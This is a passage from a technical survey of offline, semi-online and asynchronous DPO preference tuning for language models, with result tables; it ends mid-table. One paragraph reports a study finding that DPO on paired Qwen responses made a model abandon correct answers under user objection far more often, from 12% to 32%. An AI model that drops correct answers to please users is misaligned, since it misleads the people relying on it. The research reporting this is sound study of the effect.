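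Mistral also wanted to stop the models from generating endless loops of text. During training, any response with such a loop automatically loses its comparison. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) similarly reports that the rate of endless responses fell to 3.8% with online DPO, which its developers chose to avoid a mismatch between the data and the policy. Looping also adds to the compute and time needed for generation, since a looping response runs until it reaches the length limit and can hold up the rest of its batch.

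*OffSeeker* (2026) trained an agent for research tasks offline, mainly because of cost. It sampled several attempts at each task from the SFT model, then paired the two best with the two worst. This produced about 21,000 pairs of the model's own responses without any generation during DPO.

Ai2 also used offline DPO for Olmo 3, but for a different reason. It found that more fine-tuning on responses from the larger Qwen3-32B made its model worse, while DPO on data that paired those responses with ones from a much weaker model improved it. DPO also made later reinforcement learning more effective. In a test with the 7B model, SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave an average score of 71.9, and adding DPO between the two raised it to 74.1. *Thomson* (2026) likewise describes two DPO stages on prepared data, one general and one for agent tasks, as a better starting point for reinforcement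 learning.

Developers can also combine offline and online tuning, as Xu, Turki and colleagues did for the 70B version of Apertus 1.5. They added the offline stage because it improved the model's abilities more broadly. They used online DPO alone for the 8B version.

A developer that tunes preferences offline may still generate many fresh responses at another stage, as Ai2 did in reinforcement learning. Its final runs for the 32B reasoning model took about 5 days, and it later continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Generation used about five times as much computing as training for the 32B model, and about 14 times as much for the 7B model. These figures don't show how much computing online DPO would have needed, because the responses were far longer than in typical preference tuning and software checked many of the answers.

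## The case for fixed preference data

Supporters of offline tuning argue that a well-chosen fixed dataset can match fresh responses at a fraction of the cost, and that fresh responses are sometimes worse. Online tuning normally trains a model on comparisons between its own responses, and a weak model may write few good ones. A developer building a dataset in advance can use responses from stronger models, judge them more carefully and remove bad pairs before training. A fixed dataset also avoids the feedback loop with a flawed reward model that *CroCo* blamed for its online model's weaker results on Danish tasks.

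### When stored pairs work better than fresh ones

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared stored and fresh pairs over two rounds of DPO. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on human preferences, and two models that had only had SFT, Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-2. The stored pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models. For the fresh pairs, they used the same prompts and sampled two responses to each from the policy at the start of each round. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

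| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, fresh pairs improved Llama-3 three times as much as stored pairs did, but they improved Zephyr only 0.4 times as much. Phi-2 got worse with fresh pairs, but its scores differ so little that, on a test of 805 prompts, chance could explain much of the pattern.

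Sun and colleagues explain the results by dividing preference tuning into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model has learned little about what the judge prefers and learns most from diverse pairs. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already writes fairly good responses and learns most from high-quality pairs.

To test this explanation, they trained Zephyr on pairs of responses written by Llama-3. These responses were better than UltraFeedback's chosen ones, winning 58.8% of comparisons with them, but less diverse, in the sense that a model gave the two responses in a pair more similar probabilities. In the first round, Llama-3's pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback's stored pairs. After a first round on stored pairs, a second round on Llama-3's pairs raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for a second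 round on stored pairs. Neither set came from Zephyr, so whether the responses were on-policy cannot explain the reversal.

The second round on stored pairs repeated data that Zephyr had already seen, which weakens the evidence for the two stages. Quality also can't fully explain the second stage. Zephyr's own fresh responses raised its win rate by 12.5 points, a larger gain than Llama-3 got from its own, although Llama-3 had the higher AlpacaEval score at that point.

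Sun and colleagues also propose a test for which stage a model is in. For each prompt, the judge compares each of the policy's two responses with each of the two stored responses. If the stored responses win more often, the developer should train on them, and otherwise on fresh ones. They used 2,000 prompts and estimate that the test takes 3.2% of the resources needed for one pass through the training data. The policy's responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and the test correctly predicted the better data for each model. After Zephyr's first round of training on stored pairs, its share rose to 66%, and fresh pairs became the better choice, as the test predicted.

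In effect, the test measures whether the model already writes better responses than those in the dataset. The result depends on the dataset and the judge as well as the model, and it isn't always a reliable guide to which pairs to use. After a round of training on fresh pairs, Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons, yet stored pairs then improved it more. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the fresh responses, since they won 46% of comparisons when judged more strictly, against only the chosen stored responses. The test result also favored fresh pairs for a version of Llama-3 trained on stored pairs with the SLiC loss, but the model's win rate then fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

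The best runs for both Llama-3 and Zephyr ended with fresh pairs. Zephyr reached 33.3% with stored pairs followed by fresh ones, against 23.8% with stored pairs alone. On this evidence, fixed data can be a better starting point than fresh responses for a weak model, but it is a poor substitute for them once the model has improved.

### How much the chosen responses matter

A developer with a limited budget for a fixed dataset can spend it on improving the chosen responses or on making the rejected ones more informative. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the chosen responses matter far more. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8B model on different combinations.

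In an experiment on UltraFeedback prompts that kept the worst response as the rejected one, replacing a low-ranked chosen response with the best one raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 25.8% to 36.5%. Varying the rejected response from worst to second-best, while keeping the best response as the chosen one, changed the win rate by only 2.9 points. Improving the chosen response had a much smaller effect outside AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, it raised the score from 79.3 to 80.4.

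Changing one response also changes the reward gap, so Pan and colleagues ran further tests to separate the two effects. When they held the gap roughly constant, improving the chosen responses raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

These results favour fixed data if a developer has responses better than the policy's own. They don't show that such data can replace fresh responses. Tang and colleagues tested that possibility by giving their offline method higher-quality data, as a later section describes.

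### The argument that online DPO is supervised training

Pan and colleagues also argue that a simplified form of online DPO amounts to supervised fine-tuning. In this form, the chosen responses come from a fixed source, such as human writers or a stronger model, and only the rejected responses are fresh samples from the policy.

The argument starts from the weight that each pair has in the DPO gradient, which is about 0.5 when the two implicit rewards are close. If every pair has the same weight, the rejected responses have no effect on average. Training pushes down each response in proportion to how often the policy writes it, and these pushes cancel because the probabilities must still sum to one. The remaining term raises the probability of the chosen responses, exactly as SFT does, and small differences between the weights add a KL penalty. Writing π_c for the fixed source of chosen responses,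 the result is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_c}\big[\log \pi(y|x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

This requires a fixed source of chosen responses, rejected responses drawn independently from the current policy, and a β small enough to keep the weights near 0.5. The last condition is reasonable early in training, since developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1. But each weight depends on β times the difference between two log-ratios, and that difference can grow. With β at 0.1 and a difference of 20, the weight is only 0.12.

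The other two conditions don't hold in ordinary online DPO, where the policy writes both responses. The rejected response is also no longer an independent sample, because the judge chose it as the worse of the two.

A related result does hold when a judge compares two random samples from the policy. The winners and losers together are an ordinary sample of the policy's output, so their average effects on the gradient are equal and opposite. As long as all pairs are weighted equally, making the losers less likely has the same average effect as making the winners more likely, and online DPO amounts to supervised training on the winners. But the winners change as the policy changes, so a developer still has to keep generating them.

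Pan and colleagues tested their simplified form against further SFT on the same chosen responses. On UltraFeedback, the win rates were 37.6% and 35.8%, and the scores on four other tests differed by less than one point. These close results support the argument in the setting it describes.

Another experiment by Pan and colleagues supports using the model's own responses. Adding responses from the starting model to 10% of the pairs raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, but a similar change to a dataset whose chosen responses were poorer raised it by only 1.9 points. They generated these responses before training, so the experiment doesn't show that the responses need to be fresh.

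### Learning from the difference between weak responses

Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect DPO to produce responses much better than the chosen ones. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that it sometimes can. They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if it already writes better responses than either.

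They illustrated this with a model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, the average hardly changed.

A formula that Pan and colleagues derived helps to explain the extrapolation. If π_c and π_r are the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses, sampled independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

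$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y|x)}{\pi_r(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula depends on the ratio between the two distributions, and a small β greatly amplifies that ratio. If a response is 1.5 times as likely to come from the chosen source as from the rejected one, and β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the response's probability under the reference model by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, before rescaling. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it moves the policy in the same direction.

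Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model from Ai2. They took the chosen responses from one small model and the rejected responses from an even smaller one, and used no judge. The original Tülu 3 dataset used responses from much larger models and about $10,000 of judgements from GPT-4o.

| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average score after DPO |
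|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many models | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks. Generating the responses with 3B models took about 6% of the original compute. In tests with 21 pairs of Qwen models, a larger difference in quality helped until the difference reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then the benefit levelled off. Pairing a 72B model's responses with those of a 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was reducing the probability of rejected responses that were much better than Tülu's own.

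They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each classifier corresponds to a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Training a student to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions. This difference points partly in the correct direction, even if both teachers are less accurate than the student. It also contains the teachers' errors, but with many dimensions, random errors are unlikely to line up with the student's. For an 80% accurate student and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. The method may work less reliably for language models, since the differences between two of them are not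 random.

Ai2 applied delta learning when it paired strong and weak responses for *Olmo 3*. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the data for the 7B instruction-following version. In 125,000 pairs, a response from Qwen3-32B is preferred to one from Qwen3-0.6B. Another 125,000 pairs contain responses from a pool of 23 models, which GPT-4.1 judged, and 10,000 more cover longer conversations.

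Blank and colleagues found that this stage also raised the rate at which the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, from 12% to 32%. Training only on the pairs from the two Qwen models raised it to 35%, and reversing the labels on those pairs reduced it to 0.6%. They found no examples of the behaviour in the data, but Qwen3-32B does it 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and DPO appears to have passed on this difference along with the difference in quality.

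Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, question whether the method works reliably at all. On OLMo2-1B-SFT, the original judged dataset from many models raised the average score by 4.8 points, while datasets from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. They blame differences in style between the two models. If a share p_c of the chosen responses and p_r of the rejected ones have some stylistic feature, that feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

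$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For example, if 80% of the larger model's responses contain bullet points and 30% of the smaller model's do, bullet points identify the chosen response 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't remove this shortcut. Adding more models to the pool, even without a judge, partly reduced the problem for most of the models they trained. Data from a single pair of models also did worse than the judged dataset for six other models with up to 8 billion parameters, about the size of the largest model Geng and colleagues trained. The two groups generated responses with different pairs of models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

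Supporters of online tuning can reply that Geng and colleagues compared their data only with other fixed datasets, so matching Tülu 3 doesn't mean matching online tuning. Fixed pairs also provide no signal to stop when the model has taken a useful difference too far. A judge who saw fresh responses with 81 headings could start preferring responses with fewer. But online tuning would prevent the change that Blank and colleagues found only if the prompts included users who object to correct answers and the judge rewarded the model for keeping those answers.

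### Offline training for research agents

The case for fixed preference data is especially strong for agents that search the web, because each fresh attempt takes many steps and uses paid services. In a trial in *OffSeeker*, 50 updates of online GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. For the final agent, the developers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 examples of research tasks and then ran DPO on about 21,000 pairs of its own attempts.

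The table compares the result with those of two agents trained with online reinforcement learning. All the tests require web research except Humanity's Last Exam, which contains difficult academic questions.

| Test | OffSeeker 8B, SFT | OffSeeker 8B, DPO | WebExplorer 8B, online | WebSailor-v2 30B, SFT | WebSailor-v2 30B, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 | 66.0 | 74.1 |
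| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 | 28.3 | 44.1 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 35.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 23.9 | 30.6 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 | – | – |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 | – | – |

OffSeeker and WebExplorer are the same size, and each leads on three tests. OffSeeker also scores slightly higher on the Chinese BrowseComp test than an earlier 32-billion-parameter WebSailor model, which scored 25.5. OffSeeker's developers conclude that online reinforcement learning isn't necessary for a strong research agent.

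But OffSeeker already had most of its ability after SFT, and DPO added only 1.0 to 3.9 points. Online training added 6.7 to 15.8 points to WebSailor-v2. DeepDive-9B, another agent in the comparison, benefited less from online training. Its score rose 3.0 points on one test and less than one point on another, and fell 0.6 on a third. The agents also differ in their starting models and training tasks. A fair test would train the same fine-tuned model both ways, but the published results don't include one.

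The savings are also smaller than they first appear. The developers list OffSeeker's search cost as zero because it makes no searches during training, but collecting the data required them. At about 11 tool calls per task, the 33,000 examples alone involved roughly 370,000 calls. If all of these were searches, they would cost about $370 at the developers' estimated price, close to the cost of the GRPO trial. However, other researchers can reuse the published data without paying for those searches again.

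## The case for slightly stale responses

A single update changes a language model very little, so a response the model wrote ten updates ago is usually close to what it would write now. Supporters of semi-online and asynchronous tuning conclude that training responses need to be recent but don't have to come from the latest version of the model. If they are right, some GPUs can keep generating responses while others train the model on an earlier batch, and developers avoid much of the waiting that strict online tuning causes.

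### Refreshing the model every few updates

Lanchantin and colleagues tested how often the copy of the model that generates responses needs refreshing. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied s, the number of updates between refreshes, except in the GRPO runs, which were fully online. For open-ended tasks, they used 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and scored the responses with a reward model. They measured the results on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, another test built from user requests.

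| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
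| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

For online DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues report an AlpacaEval score with GPT-4o of 60.1 in one table and 62.8 in another. The format of the error margins suggests that two column headings are swapped in the table with 60.1, so 62.8 is probably correct.

On AlpacaEval, refreshing responses every ten updates (s = 10) closed 93% to 95% of the gap between offline and online DPO. The result on Arena-Hard depends on the judge. With GPT-4-1106, s = 10 was about as good as online tuning, but with GPT-4o, s = 10 closed only 39% of the gap, while s = 5 closed 95%. The 7.4-point difference between s = 10 and online DPO is well outside the error margins, so ten updates may be too many for some kinds of request.

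For mathematics, the researchers drew on about 260,000 problems. Here even a refresh interval of 100 updates did no visible harm.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
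| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The differences among the semi-online and online runs are mostly within the error margins. The gap between them and offline DPO is larger, but fresher responses may not explain all of it. In the mathematics experiments, the semi-online and online runs also updated the reference model, while the offline run kept it frozen. When the researchers froze the reference model in online runs on mathematics, the responses sometimes collapsed to very short ones and accuracy fell. On open-ended tasks, every run kept the reference model frozen, so this difference does not affect that comparison.

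An interval of 100 updates was too unstable to use on open-ended tasks. One pass over the 1,000 prompts took only about 32 updates, so the policy would have gone through them three times with responses from the same outdated copy of itself. At the same interval in mathematics, it trained on about 6,400 different problems between refreshes. The open-ended runs also had a weaker KL penalty (β of 0.01 instead of 0.1) and different optimizer settings. The experiments therefore don't show that open-ended tasks are inherently less tolerant of stale responses.

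Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model because they had limited computing power, and they didn't measure how much time semi-online tuning saved. But some developers already use it for its speed. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites queries for a large video search service and has to be retrained every week. Its developers collect preference pairs once per training phase, train on them, and then generate new ones. They say their experience fits the finding that semi-online tuning can close most of the gap.

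### Generating and training at the same time

Refreshing less often makes it possible to overlap generation and training, but a developer still has to build a system that does so. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, used separate GPUs for the two jobs. While the trainer learns from one batch, the generator writes the next with the most recent weights it has received. The first few periods go as follows:

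| Period | Generator | Trainer | Age of the training batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes batch A with model 0 | Waits | – |
| 2 | Writes batch B with model 0 | Trains model 0 on batch A, producing model 1 | 0 updates |
| 3 | Writes batch C with model 1 | Trains model 1 on batch B, producing model 2 | 1 update |
| 4 | Writes batch D with model 2 | Trains model 2 on batch C, producing model 3 | 1 update |

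From the third period on, every batch is one update old. If generation takes time G and training takes time T, a synchronous step on the same divided GPUs takes G + T, while an asynchronous step takes only as long as the slower job:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{G+T}{\max(G,T)}$$

Running generation and training at the same time can at most double the speed, and only when the two take equally long. They were nearly equal when Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K. Generation took 12.2 seconds per step on one GPU, and training took 12.8 seconds on three others. A synchronous step took 25.5 seconds. An asynchronous step should have taken about 12.9 seconds, including scoring, but took 15.1 because of the overhead of running both jobs and passing data and weights between them. Asynchronous training cut the whole run from 218 to 129 minutes, a speedup of 1.69,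 and reached 52.6% accuracy, compared with 52.2% for the synchronous run.

They also trained a chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B with online DPO. The synchronous and asynchronous versions each beat human-written answers 57.2% of the time, with GPT-4o as judge. Asynchronous training cut the time from 230 to 142 minutes according to one table, and from 213 to 154 according to another. The measured time per step fits the second pair of figures, which give a speedup of 1.38 times. In their summarization experiments, the largest model trained 25% faster asynchronously, partly because only the asynchronous version used better generation software.

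Generation and training can partly overlap without any stale responses. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system that passes responses to the trainer while the generator is still working and keeps training strictly on-policy. However, the system still has the wait between batches that strict online tuning requires. Accepting stale responses removes this wait too. It also allows longer gaps between weight transfers, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says would make it easier to spread one training run across several data centers.

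### Why DPO tolerates older responses

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested how much staleness different losses can tolerate. They generated enough responses from a summarization model for N updates, made those N updates, and then generated more, which is the same as setting s to N. Each run lasted 256 updates, so at N = 64 the model generated responses only four times. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement.

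PPO did best when every response was fresh. It was almost as good at N = 2, but its win rate fell as N grew. Stale responses mainly slowed it down, since the runs with high N reached about the same win rate for a given KL divergence but did not get as far. Stale responses hurt online DPO much less, and it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64.

Online DPO trains on two responses per prompt and PPO on one, which might have explained why DPO handles stale responses better. The researchers tested this by sampling two responses per prompt and fine-tuning the model on the better one. This method also did badly with stale responses, so they suggest that DPO's advantage comes from contrasting a good response with a bad one.

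A likely reason is that if response A is better than response B today, it will still be better after 50 updates to the policy. PPO and GRPO instead depend on how a response compares with what the policy normally writes, and that comparison goes out of date as the policy changes. The comparison between A and B stays valid, but it may stop being useful if the policy no longer writes anything like either response.

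Larger policies were also less affected by stale responses. With 2.8 billion parameters, even the run at N = 64 ended close to the best result, while the 410-million-parameter model fell well short at N = 16 and 32. Using a larger reward model didn't reduce the effect of staleness. These models are all small by current standards, but the trend is encouraging for training larger ones.

Tang and colleagues found a similar tolerance by saving all the pairs from an online run, in order, and training a new copy of the starting model on them. With the order unchanged, this repeats the online run. Mild shuffling hardly affected the win rate at a given KL divergence, but shuffling beyond a certain amount lowered it. Complete shuffling removed most of the online advantage on three of the four datasets. However, shuffling delays some pairs and moves others forward, so the test mixes the effect of staleness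 with that of training on responses from a later and usually better policy.

### How many updates are too many

The number of updates is only a rough measure of staleness, because a large update changes the policy more than a small one. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the refresh interval and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO without special correction for staleness. The table shows how many updates each run completed before its reward collapsed. The results were the same for both models.

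| Refresh interval | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 updates | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs were stable when the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when the product was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Near this limit, a developer who doubles the interval must therefore halve the learning rate. That may cancel some of the time saved, since training at a lower learning rate usually takes more updates to achieve the same improvement.

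Among the runs that collapsed, the interval did not affect the timing. Halving the learning rate doubled the number of updates before the collapse, so an unstable run could look healthy for a long time. Song and colleagues warn against mistaking a delayed collapse for stability.

By this rule, the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues should have failed. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and an interval of 100, and the product of the two was about 30 times the level at which GRPO collapsed. DPO's greater tolerance may explain much of why they didn't fail. The models also differed, and the DPO runs used an optimizer setting that makes updates smaller when gradients are weak, so the learning rates aren't directly comparable. Limits measured for GRPO are therefore a poor guide to DPO's limits.

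Besides the refresh interval, staleness comes from policy updates that happen while a response is being written or waiting in a queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the updates during writing from those during the wait. A long response can be stale by the time it is finished. It can also hold up others, as *Li²SAO* (2026) shows for GRPO with eight responses per prompt. A response that finishes early can't be used until the other seven are done, and meanwhile the trainer keeps updating the policy. Online DPO has the same problem when it picks the best and worst of several responses.

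Developers may gain little from lengthening the interval further. *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested this in a related kind of training, where a version of the model acts as the teacher. Sending out new weights every four updates instead of every two changed the speed by −1.1% to +2.0%, but made the responses 14% to 18% staler. Asynchronous training without corrections lowered average scores slightly, by 0.5 to 1.3 points across three model sizes.

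### Correcting for stale responses

Most corrections come from reinforcement learning and start from an importance weight. This is the ratio between a response's probability under the current policy π and its probability under the older policy μ that wrote it:

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}$$

If the current policy is twice as likely to write a response as the old one was, the response counts twice. On average, this makes old responses equivalent to fresh ones. But the weight is the product of the probability ratios for every token, so small changes compound. If each token in a 500-token response has become 1% more probable, the weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, and if each has become 1% less probable, the weight is below 0.01.

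A few responses can then dominate an update. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this with the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If the weights are 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the effective sample size drops to about 1.5, so the update is nearly as noisy as one based on a single response.

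The usual remedy is to cap the weights, which reduces the noise but makes the correction less accurate. Huang and colleagues found that capping only delayed the problem. With a cap of 8 and responses up to 10 updates old, a 7-billion-parameter model's effective sample size collapsed during training on mathematics, and its accuracy collapsed soon after. In a test with a smaller model and a lag of 12 updates, most of the existing methods they tried also failed.

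Their method, VCPO, keeps the cap but lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls. The learning rate is proportional to the square root of the effective sample size, so it halves when the effective sample size drops to a quarter of its normal level. VCPO also subtracts a baseline from the rewards, chosen to make the update as steady as possible. Training remained stable with responses up to 128 updates old.

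| Test | Maximum lag | Score, synchronous | Score, VCPO | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 updates | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 updates | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 updates | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

The 2.5-fold saving on AIME, a mathematics competition, came partly from stopping after 220 updates instead of 300. The saving per update was about 1.8-fold. Huang and colleagues report that the gain in speed had levelled off by a lag of 10, so stability at a lag of 128 has little practical value in their setup.

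Other corrections address parts of training that importance weights don't cover. PPO uses a second network to estimate how well a response is likely to turn out, and old data also bias this network. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BRACE*, correct this bias for a search agent and report stable training with a lag of 50 updates, with each step running at 2.46 times the speed of synchronous training. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests delays of up to 128 updates with a small Qwen model. At the longest delay, capped importance weights improved GRPO on all five benchmarks, and the paper's own method did better still. That method worked best when the reference model was refreshed periodically, much as in the DPO runs on mathematics.

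Reweighting can't add text that the old policy never wrote. *AsyncOPD* (2026) makes this point about partial responses. Once the old model has started a response, a correction can change how much the next token counts, but it can't replace that opening with one the current model would have written. The simplest alternative is to discard responses that are too old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* reports that filtering by staleness improved learning on six mathematics benchmarks.

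### The tokens that still have to be generated

Asynchronous tuning saves time by keeping GPUs busy, but the model generates just as many tokens. In the GSM8K experiment by Noukhovitch and colleagues, each step needed 12.2 seconds of work from one GPU and 12.8 seconds from three others, or about 51 GPU-seconds. The synchronous version occupied all four GPUs for 25.5 seconds, or 102 GPU-seconds, so they were idle half the time. The asynchronous version used about 60 GPU-seconds. Using older responses could save at most about 9 more, because the other 51 are spent on generation and training.

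A developer whose GPUs are already busy therefore has much less to gain from running generation and training at the same time. Chen and colleagues lost little time switching between the two, and running them at once on separate GPUs would have left the total amount of work unchanged.

Staleness can even mean generating more responses if the model learns less from each one. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* found that allowing older responses slowed early training. A run that needs more updates also needs more responses, unless it reuses some.

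Reusing responses reduces the number that must be generated. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method able to reuse earlier responses matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming with far fewer samples. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried two and three updates on each batch in online DPO. Their two smaller models reached a higher win rate from the same number of responses, but at all three model sizes the policy drifted further from its starting point to reach a given win rate.

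## The case for choosing prompts before generating

A developer can also cut generation by producing new responses only for prompts that are likely to improve the model. In any large prompt collection, the policy already answers some prompts about as well as it ever will, so new responses to those add little. Skipping them leaves more compute for the rest. But the developer has to choose prompts before seeing the new responses, so every method of this kind relies on predicting which prompts will be useful.

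Chen and colleagues propose OPTune, which regenerates responses for the prompts whose current responses score lowest with the reward model and reuses the stored pairs for the rest. They argue that a low score means more room for improvement.

### OPTune on ten prompts

Suppose a developer has ten prompts and sets ρ, the share of prompts that get new responses, to 0.5. In the first round, the policy generates two responses to every prompt and the reward model scores them. In each later round, OPTune ranks the prompts by score and regenerates responses for the lowest five. The scores below are invented, and each is for the better of a prompt's two responses.

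| Prompt | Score after round 1 | Round 2 | Score after round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | Reuse | 4.1 | Reuse |
| B | 3.6 | Reuse | 3.6 | Reuse |
| C | 3.2 | Reuse | 3.2 | Reuse |
| D | 2.9 | Reuse | 2.9 | Reuse |
| E | 2.5 | Reuse | 2.5 | Regenerate |
| F | 2.2 | Regenerate | 2.8 | Regenerate |
| G | 1.7 | Regenerate | 3.0 | Reuse |
| H | 1.1 | Regenerate | 1.4 | Regenerate |
| I | 0.6 | Regenerate | 2.4 | Regenerate |
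| J | −0.3 | Regenerate | −0.2 | Regenerate |

After round 2, prompt G has risen into the upper half and pushed E into the lower half, so E gets new responses in round 3. Prompt J stays at the bottom and uses compute for new responses in every round. New responses replace the old ones even if they score worse.

The ranking takes almost no compute, since the scores already exist. The policy still trains on all ten pairs in every round, so OPTune saves generation time but no training time. That limits the speedup to 1.56 at ρ = 0.5, as calculated earlier.

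Reused pairs also affect training differently from new ones. Chen and colleagues use the previous round's policy as the reference model, so both implicit rewards reset to zero at the start of each round. A reused pair therefore returns to a weight of 0.5 in the DPO gradient, even if the policy fitted it well in the last round. A pair that stays in the upper half for three rounds pushes the policy in the same direction three times.

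### OPTune against random choice

Chen and colleagues drew 48,000 prompts at random from UltraChat, a public collection of 200,000, and started from an SFT version of Zephyr-7B. In the first of three rounds, they generated responses for every prompt and gave all the OPTune runs that same starting point. They also trained comparison models, some that regenerated responses for every prompt and others that regenerated the same share as OPTune but for randomly chosen prompts. The random runs are the important control because they show whether the choice of prompts matters or whether regenerating fewer responses is harmless however the prompts are chosen.

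The table gives results after the third round. The models in the AlpacaEval column were trained with a version of the DPO loss that gives more weight to pairs with a large reward gap. The benchmark average covers four tests of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics.

| Prompts regenerated | How chosen | AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
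| All | – | 15.43 | 56.82 |
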